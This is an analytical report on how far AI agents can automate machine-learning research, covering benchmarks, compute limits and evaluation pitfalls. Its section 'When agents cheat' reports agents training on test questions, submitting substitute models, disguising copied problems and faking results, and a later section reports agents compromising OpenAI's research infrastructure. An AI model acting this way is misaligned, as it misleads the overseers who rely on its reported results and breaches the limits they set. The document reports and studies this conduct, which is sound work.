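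METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with human experts on problems of this kind. It has seven environments, each with a starting solution, one to six powerful graphics chips and a way to score progress. In one, the task is to speed up a routine that runs on graphics chips, and in another it is to make GPT-2 better at answering questions. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

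Whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, and submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most scored close to zero, but occasionally one was excellent. Both models found a version of the graphics-chip routine that beat those of all nine experts who worked on it. Rapid guessing works well while there are easy gains left. The experts made slower progress at first but used the additional hours better, probably because they had come to understand the problem.

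Those models are now two years old. A test in which Anthropic has Claude speed up some training code gives an idea of the progress since then. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold gain as a speed-up of real training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The starting code must have left a lot, because if the fast version does the same arithmetic, the slow one used at most about 2% of the chip's capacity. A laboratory that spends millions of dollars on a training run wouldn't use code that inefficient.

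Google's results with AlphaEvolve are a better guide to what agents can gain in production code. AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, tests the changes automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025 Google said that AlphaEvolve had made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. This implies that the routine took only about 5% of the training time. Saving 1% of such an expensive run is worth a lot of money, but it brings the next model forward by at most about a day for every hundred days of training.

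### Contests and speed records

Some tests of machine-learning skill measure little of what a laboratory needs. MLE-bench consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 system built around a language model did well enough for a medal in up to 47% of these contests. Newer agents can probably do better. But Chi and colleagues object that these contests are won by reshaping the input data and combining several models, while the agent uses a standard learning algorithm and never edits it. An agent could therefore win every contest without finding anything useful for training the next language model.

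*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) is closer to laboratory work. It draws on a public competition to train a GPT-2 model in the shortest time. In each of 19 tasks, the agent gets the program behind one record and tries to match the next record, with or without a description of what changed between them. Rank and colleagues note that even with these descriptions, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speed-up. Agents at that time therefore often failed to implement improvements that people had already found and described.

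### Ten hours to post-train a small model

PostTrainBench has an agent carry out all of post-training. The agent receives one of four small pre-trained models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and must improve the model's score on one of seven benchmarks, which makes 28 combinations. It has ten hours, internet access and one H100, a graphics chip that laboratories commonly use, but receives no training data or starter code.

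In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The agent found a suitable dataset online, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test questions, and began training on about 203,000 examples. Training hit a time limit after almost six hours, with only 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, and added a missing file that the finished model needed to load. This model solved 29% of the problems, compared with none before training. With 30,000 examples and a second pass through them, it solved 37%. The language-model fees came to $4.62. A more experienced person would probably have estimated the training time before starting, but the agent recovered without help.

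Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average in March 2026. Its average over the four models looks rather different when compared with two other ways of improving the score. The first, few-shot prompting, leaves the pre-trained model unchanged and shows it a few solved examples before each question. The second uses the official post-trained version from the model's developer.

| Benchmark | Pre-trained model | With few-shot prompting | After training by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
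|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

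The agent tripled the average score, but few-shot prompting, which requires no training, achieves most of that gain. Nearly all of the agent's lead over few-shot prompting comes from function calling, where the model has to write a request to another program with every detail in the right format. Training helped with this, but examples hardly did. On the other six benchmarks, the agent's models did better than few-shot prompting on two and worse on four. Pre-trained models often fail the benchmarks because they give their answers in the wrong form, and a few examples can correct that about as well as ten hours of training.

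GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this benchmark, while Google's official version scores 67%. Google's engineers had far more computing power, but they were making a general assistant that has to hold conversations, write code, work in many languages and behave safely. The agent only had to raise one score, and PostTrainBench doesn't test whether the resulting model can still do anything else. For the team that wants its model to repair bugs across several files, a large gain on bug repair wouldn't be worthwhile if the model could no longer explain its repairs.

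The agents also used conservative methods. They nearly always trained the model to imitate worked examples. Only the agents that ran on Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and they used it only as a second stage. The agents put most of their effort into revising the data and settings, sometimes writing ten versions of the same script.

But the gap to the official models was closing quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 scored more than twice that about six months later. More capable agents have appeared since March, so the 23.2% figure is probably out of date.

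### Changing how a model learns

An improvement to the learning method itself is especially valuable because every later training run can use it. AI4AI-Bench tests whether agents can find such improvements. Chi and colleagues took ten research projects, each with a different kind of training, and asked agents to improve each project's method. An agent has four hours on one graphics chip and can run a quick approximate test any number of times. It then submits only its code. The benchmark runs the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model with a test that the agent has never had access to.

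The original method gets 0.1 points and a perfect result gets 1. If $b$ is the original method's result, $x$ is the agent's and $x^*$ is the best value that the measure allows, an agent that improves on the original scores

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{x - b}{x^* - b}.$$

For example, if the original method solves 40% of the problems and the agent's version solves 70%, the agent has covered half of the remaining distance and scores 0.55. (For some measures, the formula uses a logarithm of the result.)

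Across 290 attempts, the average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. These scores are better than they look, because a score of 1 is often impossible. On one task, it would require a language model that predicts every next word with certainty. There is also no human score to compare them with. But the comparison with the original method is fair, since both versions ran on the same hardware with the same time limit. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent ended with something worse than it started with or with nothing usable.

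The gains were also very uneven. On the task of fine-tuning a model to write programs, only two of the 29 configurations clearly beat the original method, and the better one raised the success rate from 12.7% to 13.8%. Another task is to combine 72 image-recognition models into one. One agent built a tool that evaluated a combination in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, yet no agent improved the final accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. Faster testing may not have helped much because the available ideas were all about equally good.

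Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 changed only how the training was run, such as its length, the learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for instance by altering the loss function or the training examples. These averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest.

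This doesn't prove that agents would do better by always trying the deeper changes, because the stronger agents made them more often. But when Chi and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning allowed from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Some of the caution that agents showed in PostTrainBench may therefore come from how people run them. In Kang and colleagues' experiments on choosing data, Claude also tried more new approaches under a stricter instruction.

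Some of the most successful submissions came from a project that trains a language model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The original version uses reinforcement learning, and its model solves 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents raised this to 100% by generating large numbers of puzzles, labelling every step with the best move and training the model to copy those moves.

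This solution is excellent for a laboratory that wants a model to solve Sokoban, but useless for one that uses Sokoban to develop better reinforcement learning, because that laboratory's real problems don't come with the best move for every step. The agents broke no rules, but the score didn't show which aim their solution served, and a person would have had to read the code to find out.

### When agents cheat

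Other agents did break the rules. In PostTrainBench, agents may not train on the test questions or submit a different model from the one they received, and a language model checks each run for violations. This checker flagged 23 violations by five agents in a later round of runs. One agent loaded the entire graduate-level science test and trained on ten copies of it. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training, submitted the official version of its model, and admitted this in a code comment. Opus 4.6 copied problems from the Python test into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

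Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But the pattern isn't consistent, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no violations.

Some violations look more like forgetting than deceit. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. After several hours and many failed attempts, it did so anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context. The same agent repeatedly trained on the function-calling test, which the dataset's publisher had confusingly labelled as training data. This casts some doubt on its win over Google. A flagged run is given the pre-trained model's score, so the run that reached 89% presumably passed the check. However, Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the check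 can miss violations.

Cheating was even more common in a test of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gave them 48 published research projects and asked them to beat the result in each paper. An audit looked for signs of faked work, such as results typed directly into the code or missing records of training. With a standard scaffold (the program around the model), it flagged a third of Claude's six-hour runs and 48% of its twelve-hour runs. For GPT-5, the rate was about 10% at both lengths.

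Moukpe and colleagues also tried their own scaffold, which explores several solutions in parallel, returns to earlier ones when it gets stuck and analyses what went wrong. With this scaffold, GPT-5 succeeded in 34% of six-hour runs, instead of 9%, and in 49% of twelve-hour runs. The audit flagged none of the runs by either model. An agent with a better way to make progress may be less likely to fake it. But they didn't test which part of the scaffold made the difference or how often the audit misses cheating, so they don't claim that the scaffold would prevent cheating elsewhere.

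The success rates also warrant caution because any improvement over the published figure counts as a success, however small, and some small improvements may be luck. The five best tasks accounted for 58% to 98% of the total improvement, depending on the model and scaffold.

A team can make cheating harder. Karpathy prevented the agent from changing how the loss was measured, and Chi and colleagues kept the final test hidden until the agent had finished. When the final test is hidden, however, the agent must rely on a substitute that may favour different changes. In one AI4AI-Bench task, the quick test measures whether the molecules a model generates are chemically valid, varied and new, while the final test measures how well the model predicts real molecules. An agent could therefore improve steadily on the quick test without improving on the final one.

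### From small models to large ones

As with data mixtures, a laboratory has to search on small models and rely on the results carrying over to large ones. Autoresearch's changes carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, which is encouraging. But Karpathy's larger model, which trained in about two hours, is still tiny by the standards of a leading laboratory.

Anthropic's experiment was less encouraging. Its agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

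One reason for such failures is that a short trial favours changes that help early. A higher learning rate might lower the loss quickly in the first five minutes but make a run of several weeks unstable. Similarly, a small model might beat one twice its size because it gets through more text in five minutes, even though the larger one would overtake it within an hour. An agent that picks the small model has correctly found the better one for a five-minute run, but the goal is a model that does well after longer training.

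Karpathy expects laboratories to deal with this by having many agents tune small models and then testing the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. He admits this is much more complex than his experiment but calls it "just engineering". Testing in stages catches changes that only work on small models, but it misses changes that only help large ones, because they fail the first five-minute trial and the agent undoes them.

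## Running experiments: computing power and infrastructure

Karpathy's agent got a result every five minutes. Larger experiments run on dozens or thousands of chips that many researchers share, so results may come days or weeks after the code is written. Agents can reduce some of this delay, but much of it depends on how many chips the laboratory has.

### From a finished program to a result

Suppose the bug-repair team wants to train its model on 64 graphics chips. The job enters a queue. A scheduler, the program that allocates the machines, starts the job once 64 chips are free at the same time and nothing more urgent is waiting.

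When a training job runs on several machines, each needs the same software version, its own part of the data and a working connection to the others. The machines usually combine their results after every training step, so all of them wait for the slowest. A wrong setting on one machine can therefore stop the whole job.

Large jobs also fail often because they have so many parts. If a machine breaks down once every three years on average, a job on 1,000 machines has a breakdown about once a day. To limit the lost work, the training program regularly saves a copy of the model, and after a failure it restarts from the latest copy. Somebody also has to watch for faults that don't stop the program, such as a sudden rise in the loss.

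If a 64-chip job crashes at midnight and the chips sit idle until someone notices at 9 a.m., the team loses 576 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour). An agent that restarts the job within minutes saves nearly all of that time. Agents are already fairly good at monitoring runs, but OpenAI reports that, on their own, they succeed at only 35% of tasks that involve launching a run.

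### Repairs and requests for help

Agents can also trace faults. When tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing at Anthropic, Claude traced the problem to a debugging setting by working through the running jobs and testing one setting at a time. It then reproduced the crash reliably before confirming a fix. A person would have needed days to do this. If the jobs would otherwise have stayed down for that long, the company saved a great deal of machine time as well as an engineer's time.

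The case suited an agent because each test had a clear outcome, either a crash or a job that kept running. If the flag had made every model slightly worse, Claude would have needed many long runs to distinguish its effect from chance. Anthropic chose this example from its most open-ended category of tasks, in which Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the 76% figure is less convincing than the rise.

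At OpenAI, agents seem to have replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from colleagues. OpenAI found that the number of new posts per day had fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. The company knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up those questions. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw attendance fall in 2026. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems.

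The fall in questions is decent evidence that agents solve many routine problems, since a researcher whose job still won't start would probably go back to the channel. It doesn't show that the agents' answers were right. People may also share less information when they ask each other fewer questions. An employee quoted by Anthropic described requests such as "Can you help me get this script running?" as small favours that kept people aware of each other's work. A support team that no longer hears about the same fault from ten people may also take longer to notice that the system itself needs repair.

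### A budget with a fixed number of chips

Anthropic says that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, though they still use computing power.

Suppose a team has 60,000 GPU-hours a month and each trial uses 500, which is enough for 120 trials. Its five researchers can each write the code for ten trials a month, so the team runs 50. If agents make the researchers ten times more productive at programming, they can prepare 500 trials a month, but the team still has only enough computing power for 120. The number of trials it runs therefore rises only 2.4-fold.

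The gain depends on the size of the trials:

| GPU-hours per trial | Trials the chips can run | Trials run before agents | Trials run with agents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 | None |
| 500 | 120 | 50 | 120 | 2.4-fold |
| 100 | 600 | 50 | 500 | 10-fold |

A real laboratory probably gains less than the middle row suggests. Before it had agents, this team left more than half of its chips idle. Chips are expensive, so most companies would have given the spare ones to another team or used them to run larger trials.

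The laboratory could also use its savings on programming to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a laboratory cut its spending on these salaries by 90% and spent the savings on chips, it would have about 45% more computing power. The gain would be smaller in practice because agents run on chips too. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power laboratories use to run AI systems for their own research.

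Experiments already take up most of a laboratory's research computing. One estimate in the same paper is that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, is that testing whether an algorithm still works on larger models takes a lot of computing.

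The number of experiments has nevertheless grown. In August 2026, OpenAI recorded more experiments per active experimenter than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. Its supply of computing power and the use of its coding agents had both grown, and the company doesn't separate their effects.

### How far labour can replace chips

The budget assumes that extra labour can't replace chips at all. In practice, a researcher with more time can design trials more carefully and may learn as much from fewer of them. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues also used for AI and human effort in software. Let $K$ be the computing power for research, $L$ the labour of people and AI systems, and $F$ the effective research effort that they produce together. The usual formula is

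$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of computing power and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. If $\sigma$ is below 1, computing power and labour are complements. Adding labour to a fixed number of chips then helps less and less, and research effort can't rise above a certain limit. If $\sigma$ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. At exactly 1 the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, which has no limit either.

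With equal weights and a fixed number of chips, research effort rises by these factors:

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit |

Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether better algorithms alone, with no new hardware, could cause a runaway acceleration in AI progress. In other parts of the economy, estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI progress to between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. The estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7, which gives a limit of about six times.

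For a tenfold increase in labour, the exact elasticity matters little unless it is well below 1. Raising the elasticity from 0.83 to 1 increases the result only from 2.8 to 3.2. The elasticity matters far more for forecasts in which millions of AI researchers work on the same chips.

The result also depends on the weights given to labour and computing power. According to an automatic summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one calculation sets the elasticity to 1 but gives computing power two-thirds of the weight. Ten times the labour then raises research effort only 2.2-fold. In that calculation, the shortage of chips cuts the returns to research to about a third, below the level at which an acceleration could sustain itself.

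### One dataset, two answers

To estimate the elasticity for AI laboratories, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how four of them had responded to changing prices. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies that

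$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of computing power. If labour becomes twice as expensive relative to computing and the company doubles its computing power per employee, the elasticity is 1. A larger response means a higher elasticity.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power as 2.58. At that value, computing power per employee rises sixfold each time the relative price of labour doubles, so the two looked like good substitutes. They then measured the supply of experiments differently, dividing total research computing power by the amount needed to train the company's leading models. This gives the number of experiments the company can run at close to full size. With this measure, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this one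 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

The two answers differ because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the leading model needs a hundred times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. During the years in the study, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they wanted calculations, they bought far more of something that had become cheap, as they would if it could replace labour. But if they wanted large experiments, they kept paying for something whose price had risen faster than wages, presumably because researchers couldn't do without it.

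The data don't clearly show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if total computing were the right measure, adjusting for the size of the leading models shouldn't change the estimate, but it changed it completely. This favours counting large experiments, but the data for that version are worse. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This meant assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the estimate badly wrong. They also had to count all employees as researchers and estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

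Substitution also looks less certain in one of their checks. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity for total computing fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a limit, although a very high one in this case. Both authors later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive. That description is fair because the findings rest on 27 observations.

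If the elasticity is below 1, AI labour can't sustain an acceleration on a fixed number of chips, however capable it becomes, unless each discovery makes the next so much easier that even a constant team of people would keep speeding up. Whitfill and Wu consider this exception fairly implausible, and evidence from other industries is also against it.

### Getting more from the same chips

Extra labour can reduce the computing time each experiment needs. In the invented budget, the limit was 120 trials because each used 500 GPU-hours. If agents rewrite the training program to run twice as fast, the same chips can run 240. The team could also stop bad trials early. If four out of five look hopeless after a tenth of the run and are stopped there, the average falls from 500 to 140 GPU-hours, and the chips can run about 430 trials. With both improvements they could run about 860, more than the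 500 that the team can prepare, so programming would be the constraint again.

Choosing better trials has a similar effect. If better preparation raises the share of trials that produce a useful improvement from one in twenty to one in ten, the team finds as many improvements as it would have with twice the chips. Agents can also check a program for errors on one chip before running it on 64, which avoids wasting computing time on a failed run.

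Forethought makes a broader version of this argument. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The number of experiments can therefore grow even if the number of chips doesn't. The number of full-size experiments doesn't grow, however, because the laboratory also uses the improvement to train a more capable leading model, and full-size experiments have to match that model.

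The note has two replies. First, researchers may be able to learn what they need from small experiments. Second, over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world had enough chips for fewer of these runs. If progress in algorithms depended on them, it should have slowed, but it didn't.

That history is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence against a milder shortage. Staff at the leading laboratories was also growing by a factor of two to three each year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The additional researchers may have made up for the missing large experiments, at an increasing cost.

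Forethought also doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while the forecasts involve increases of many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. The note mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. The median guess was six times as fast as now. The survey is very small, but it is reasonable to think that better ideas would save more computing power than extra workers would.

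The note concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly on the grounds that it is implausible that unlimited brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold. Someone who believes that experiments are the main constraint would dispute that premise. The note gives a 10–40% chance that algorithms could improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, but warns that its methods and conclusions are rough.

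### Effects that appear only at scale

Most ways of using fewer chips depend on small experiments being informative about larger models. To check whether they are, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances in algorithms and ran some small tests of its own. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by one of the team and published by Epoch AI, reports that the largest advances took a lot of computing power to develop and confirm, and that researchers couldn't have just found them on small models and scaled them up.

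Another estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for pre-training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Over four years, that is a fivefold reduction for small models and a 39-fold reduction for the largest. A laboratory that tested its ideas only on small models would have badly underestimated the best of them and might have discarded some.

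Researchers can reduce this risk by testing an idea at several sizes. If it saves 2% on a small model, 4% on one ten times larger and 6% on one ten times larger again, the trend suggests it is worth trying at full size. This takes far less computing than testing everything at full size, but it fails if the benefit only appears above the largest size tested. Whitfill and Wu also show that their conclusion about acceleration would hold even if researchers could extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size. A laboratory could then run a thousand times as many informative experiments, but this gain would happen only once. To keep overcoming a shortage of chips, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

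Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could measure the value of chips and labour directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. OpenAI reports that when it asked its staff a related question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months.

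The supply of chips has also been growing, about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate in the same paper by Cunningham and colleagues. A shortage limits how fast research can go in a given year, but the limit rises as companies buy more chips. Better models can also bring in revenue to pay for more chips, although building factories and power stations takes much longer than editing a training program.

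### What safeguards cost

Safeguards can also take up time and computing power. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI says that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Until 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning on models in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, its most capable at the time, was done to test the new safety and security measures.

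On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have dangerous cyber abilities led to further restrictions on that model. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, this increase made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by about 2%.

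Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* points out that restrictions on one model may therefore move computing power to other research without slowing the overall pace. The August figures are consistent with that, but they measure how heavily the chips were used rather than how much researchers learned. The teams presumably chose Astra because they expected more from it than from the alternatives. The July restrictions had a different effect because they applied to infrastructure that many projects shared, so teams couldn't avoid them just by switching models.

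Some delays don't appear in figures on chip use. Suppose every experiment needs a security check that takes a day. A team with a hundred independent experiments can keep its chips busy by running some while others wait for approval. But if a team needs to run ten two-day experiments, each depending on the last, the checks stretch the work from 20 days to 30.

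## Evaluation: deciding whether a result is real

When an experiment finishes, someone has to decide whether its result is real. For the team that wants its model to repair bugs spanning several files, this involves three jobs. The first is to build a test by choosing tasks and writing a rule that separates good repairs from bad ones. The second is to run the old and new models on the test and collect the scores. The third is to judge, if the new model scores four points higher, whether it really repairs bugs better.

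Running tests is mostly ordinary programming, and agents have become good at it. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding et al., 2026) tested earlier agents on 461 tasks based on experiments in 51 AI papers. The agents scored 20–35% on single aspects, such as the design or the code, but only 0.5% of their experiments were complete and ran. This is roughly the result to expect from those scores, since an agent that gets each of four parts right 30% of the time gets all four right less than 1% of the time. More recently, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026), agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and they did all the engineering without human help.

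AI agents are much worse at building tests than at running them. Newsroom America reported that METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and OpenAI's agents usually fail when they have to build a training or evaluation environment. An agent that runs a test soon finds out whether its program works, but it gets no such feedback on a test it has built, because a bad test also gives every model a score.

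### Wrong results from working code

A program can do what its author intended and still produce a false result. One common cause is leakage, which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). They define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it has to predict, caused by how the data were collected, sampled or prepared.

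Suppose a company trains a model to predict which bug reports will turn out to be serious. The training data includes the number of engineers who worked on each bug, and the model learns that bugs with many engineers are serious. It does very well on old reports but is useless on new ones, because nobody has started work on those bugs yet. The code has no error, and testing on old reports held out from training doesn't reveal the problem, because those reports also include the number of engineers.

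Kapoor and Narayanan found 20 papers, from 17 fields, that documented errors in their field's use of machine learning. Leakage was a problem in every field, and the errors affected 329 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan present these figures as a lower bound because fields use different names for the same mistakes, so a search can't find them all. The survey counts only known failures, so it doesn't measure what share of all papers have leakage. But it shows that trained researchers often miss leakage, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that its agents or its staff will notice it.

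With language models, the usual form of leakage is test questions in the training data. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on post-training, Lambert reports that the developers of the Tülu 3 model found benchmark questions in several popular public datasets. Laboratories search for word sequences that the training and test data share, but this misses reworded questions. Researchers can also change the numbers in a mathematics problem and check whether the model can still solve it. Qwen models improved on benchmarks even after reinforcement learning with random rewards. Such rewards contain no information about the right answers, and Lambert thinks the improvement makes sense only if the models had already seen the questions.

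A weak baseline can be just as misleading. The baseline is the existing method that researchers compare with their new one. If the bug-repair team spends two weeks tuning a new training recipe and runs the old recipe once with its default settings, a four-point gain may come mostly from the tuning. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write research papers and found that all three tended to choose older baselines, even when their papers mentioned newer ones.

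The comparison also has to use the same surrounding software and time limits. According to Lambert, GPT-5.2 gains 6 to 15 points on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark when given three to five times as long for each task. Two laboratories can therefore publish quite different scores for equally good models.

### Choosing the best of several runs

Two identical runs also rarely get exactly the same score, because a training program usually starts from random numbers and a language model chooses its words partly at random. A team that runs the same program several times and reports the best score will therefore seem to have improved the program.

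Suppose the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (roughly, how far a score typically lies from the mean). With two runs, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the distance between them. The expected average is $\mu$ and the expected distance is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.13\sigma$, so the higher score is expected to lie about $0.56\sigma$ above the mean.

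For $n$ runs, let $\Phi(z)$ be the chance that one score falls below $\mu + z\sigma$. The best score falls below that point only if all $n$ scores do, which has probability $\Phi(z)^n$. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the best score, and averaging over that density gives

$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, n \, \phi(z) \, \Phi(z)^{n-1} \, dz,$$

where $\phi$ is the bell curve itself. The integral is about 1.16 for five runs and 1.54 for ten.

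Lambert reports how much scores varied when the developers of another model, Olmo 3, repeated the same tests on the same models. The standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.25 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows how much a team would appear to gain by reporting only its best run.

| Identical runs | Best run, in standard deviations above the mean | Apparent gain on GPQA | Apparent gain on MATH |
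|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.7 points | 0.6 points |

These figures include only the noise from testing. Training the model again from a different random start would add more.

This effect can also inflate an agent's best score when it tries different changes instead of repeating the same run. If it tries a hundred changes and none makes a difference, the best should still score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Karpathy's 20 changes also sped up the training of a larger model, which is better evidence than a high score among many attempts.

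METR asked six models to speed up an already highly optimised program that trains a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, which are so small that a team can easily mistake noise for a real gain.

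To compare two methods fairly, a team can report the average of all runs, or choose the best version, rerun it, and report only the new scores. Both methods need the same number of runs and the same tuning effort. The team should also keep one test unused until the end, as Chi and colleagues did with AI4AI-Bench.

The number of runs depends on the size of the gain. If each method gets $n$ runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error (its own typical random variation) of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a true difference $d$ to be twice the standard error, the team needs

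$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each method. If $\sigma$ is 1.5 points, two runs of each are enough for a four-point gain, but a one-point gain requires 18 of each. Even then, the measured difference will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. At 500 GPU-hours a run, those 36 runs would take 18,000 hours, nearly a third of the monthly budget of the invented team in the previous section.

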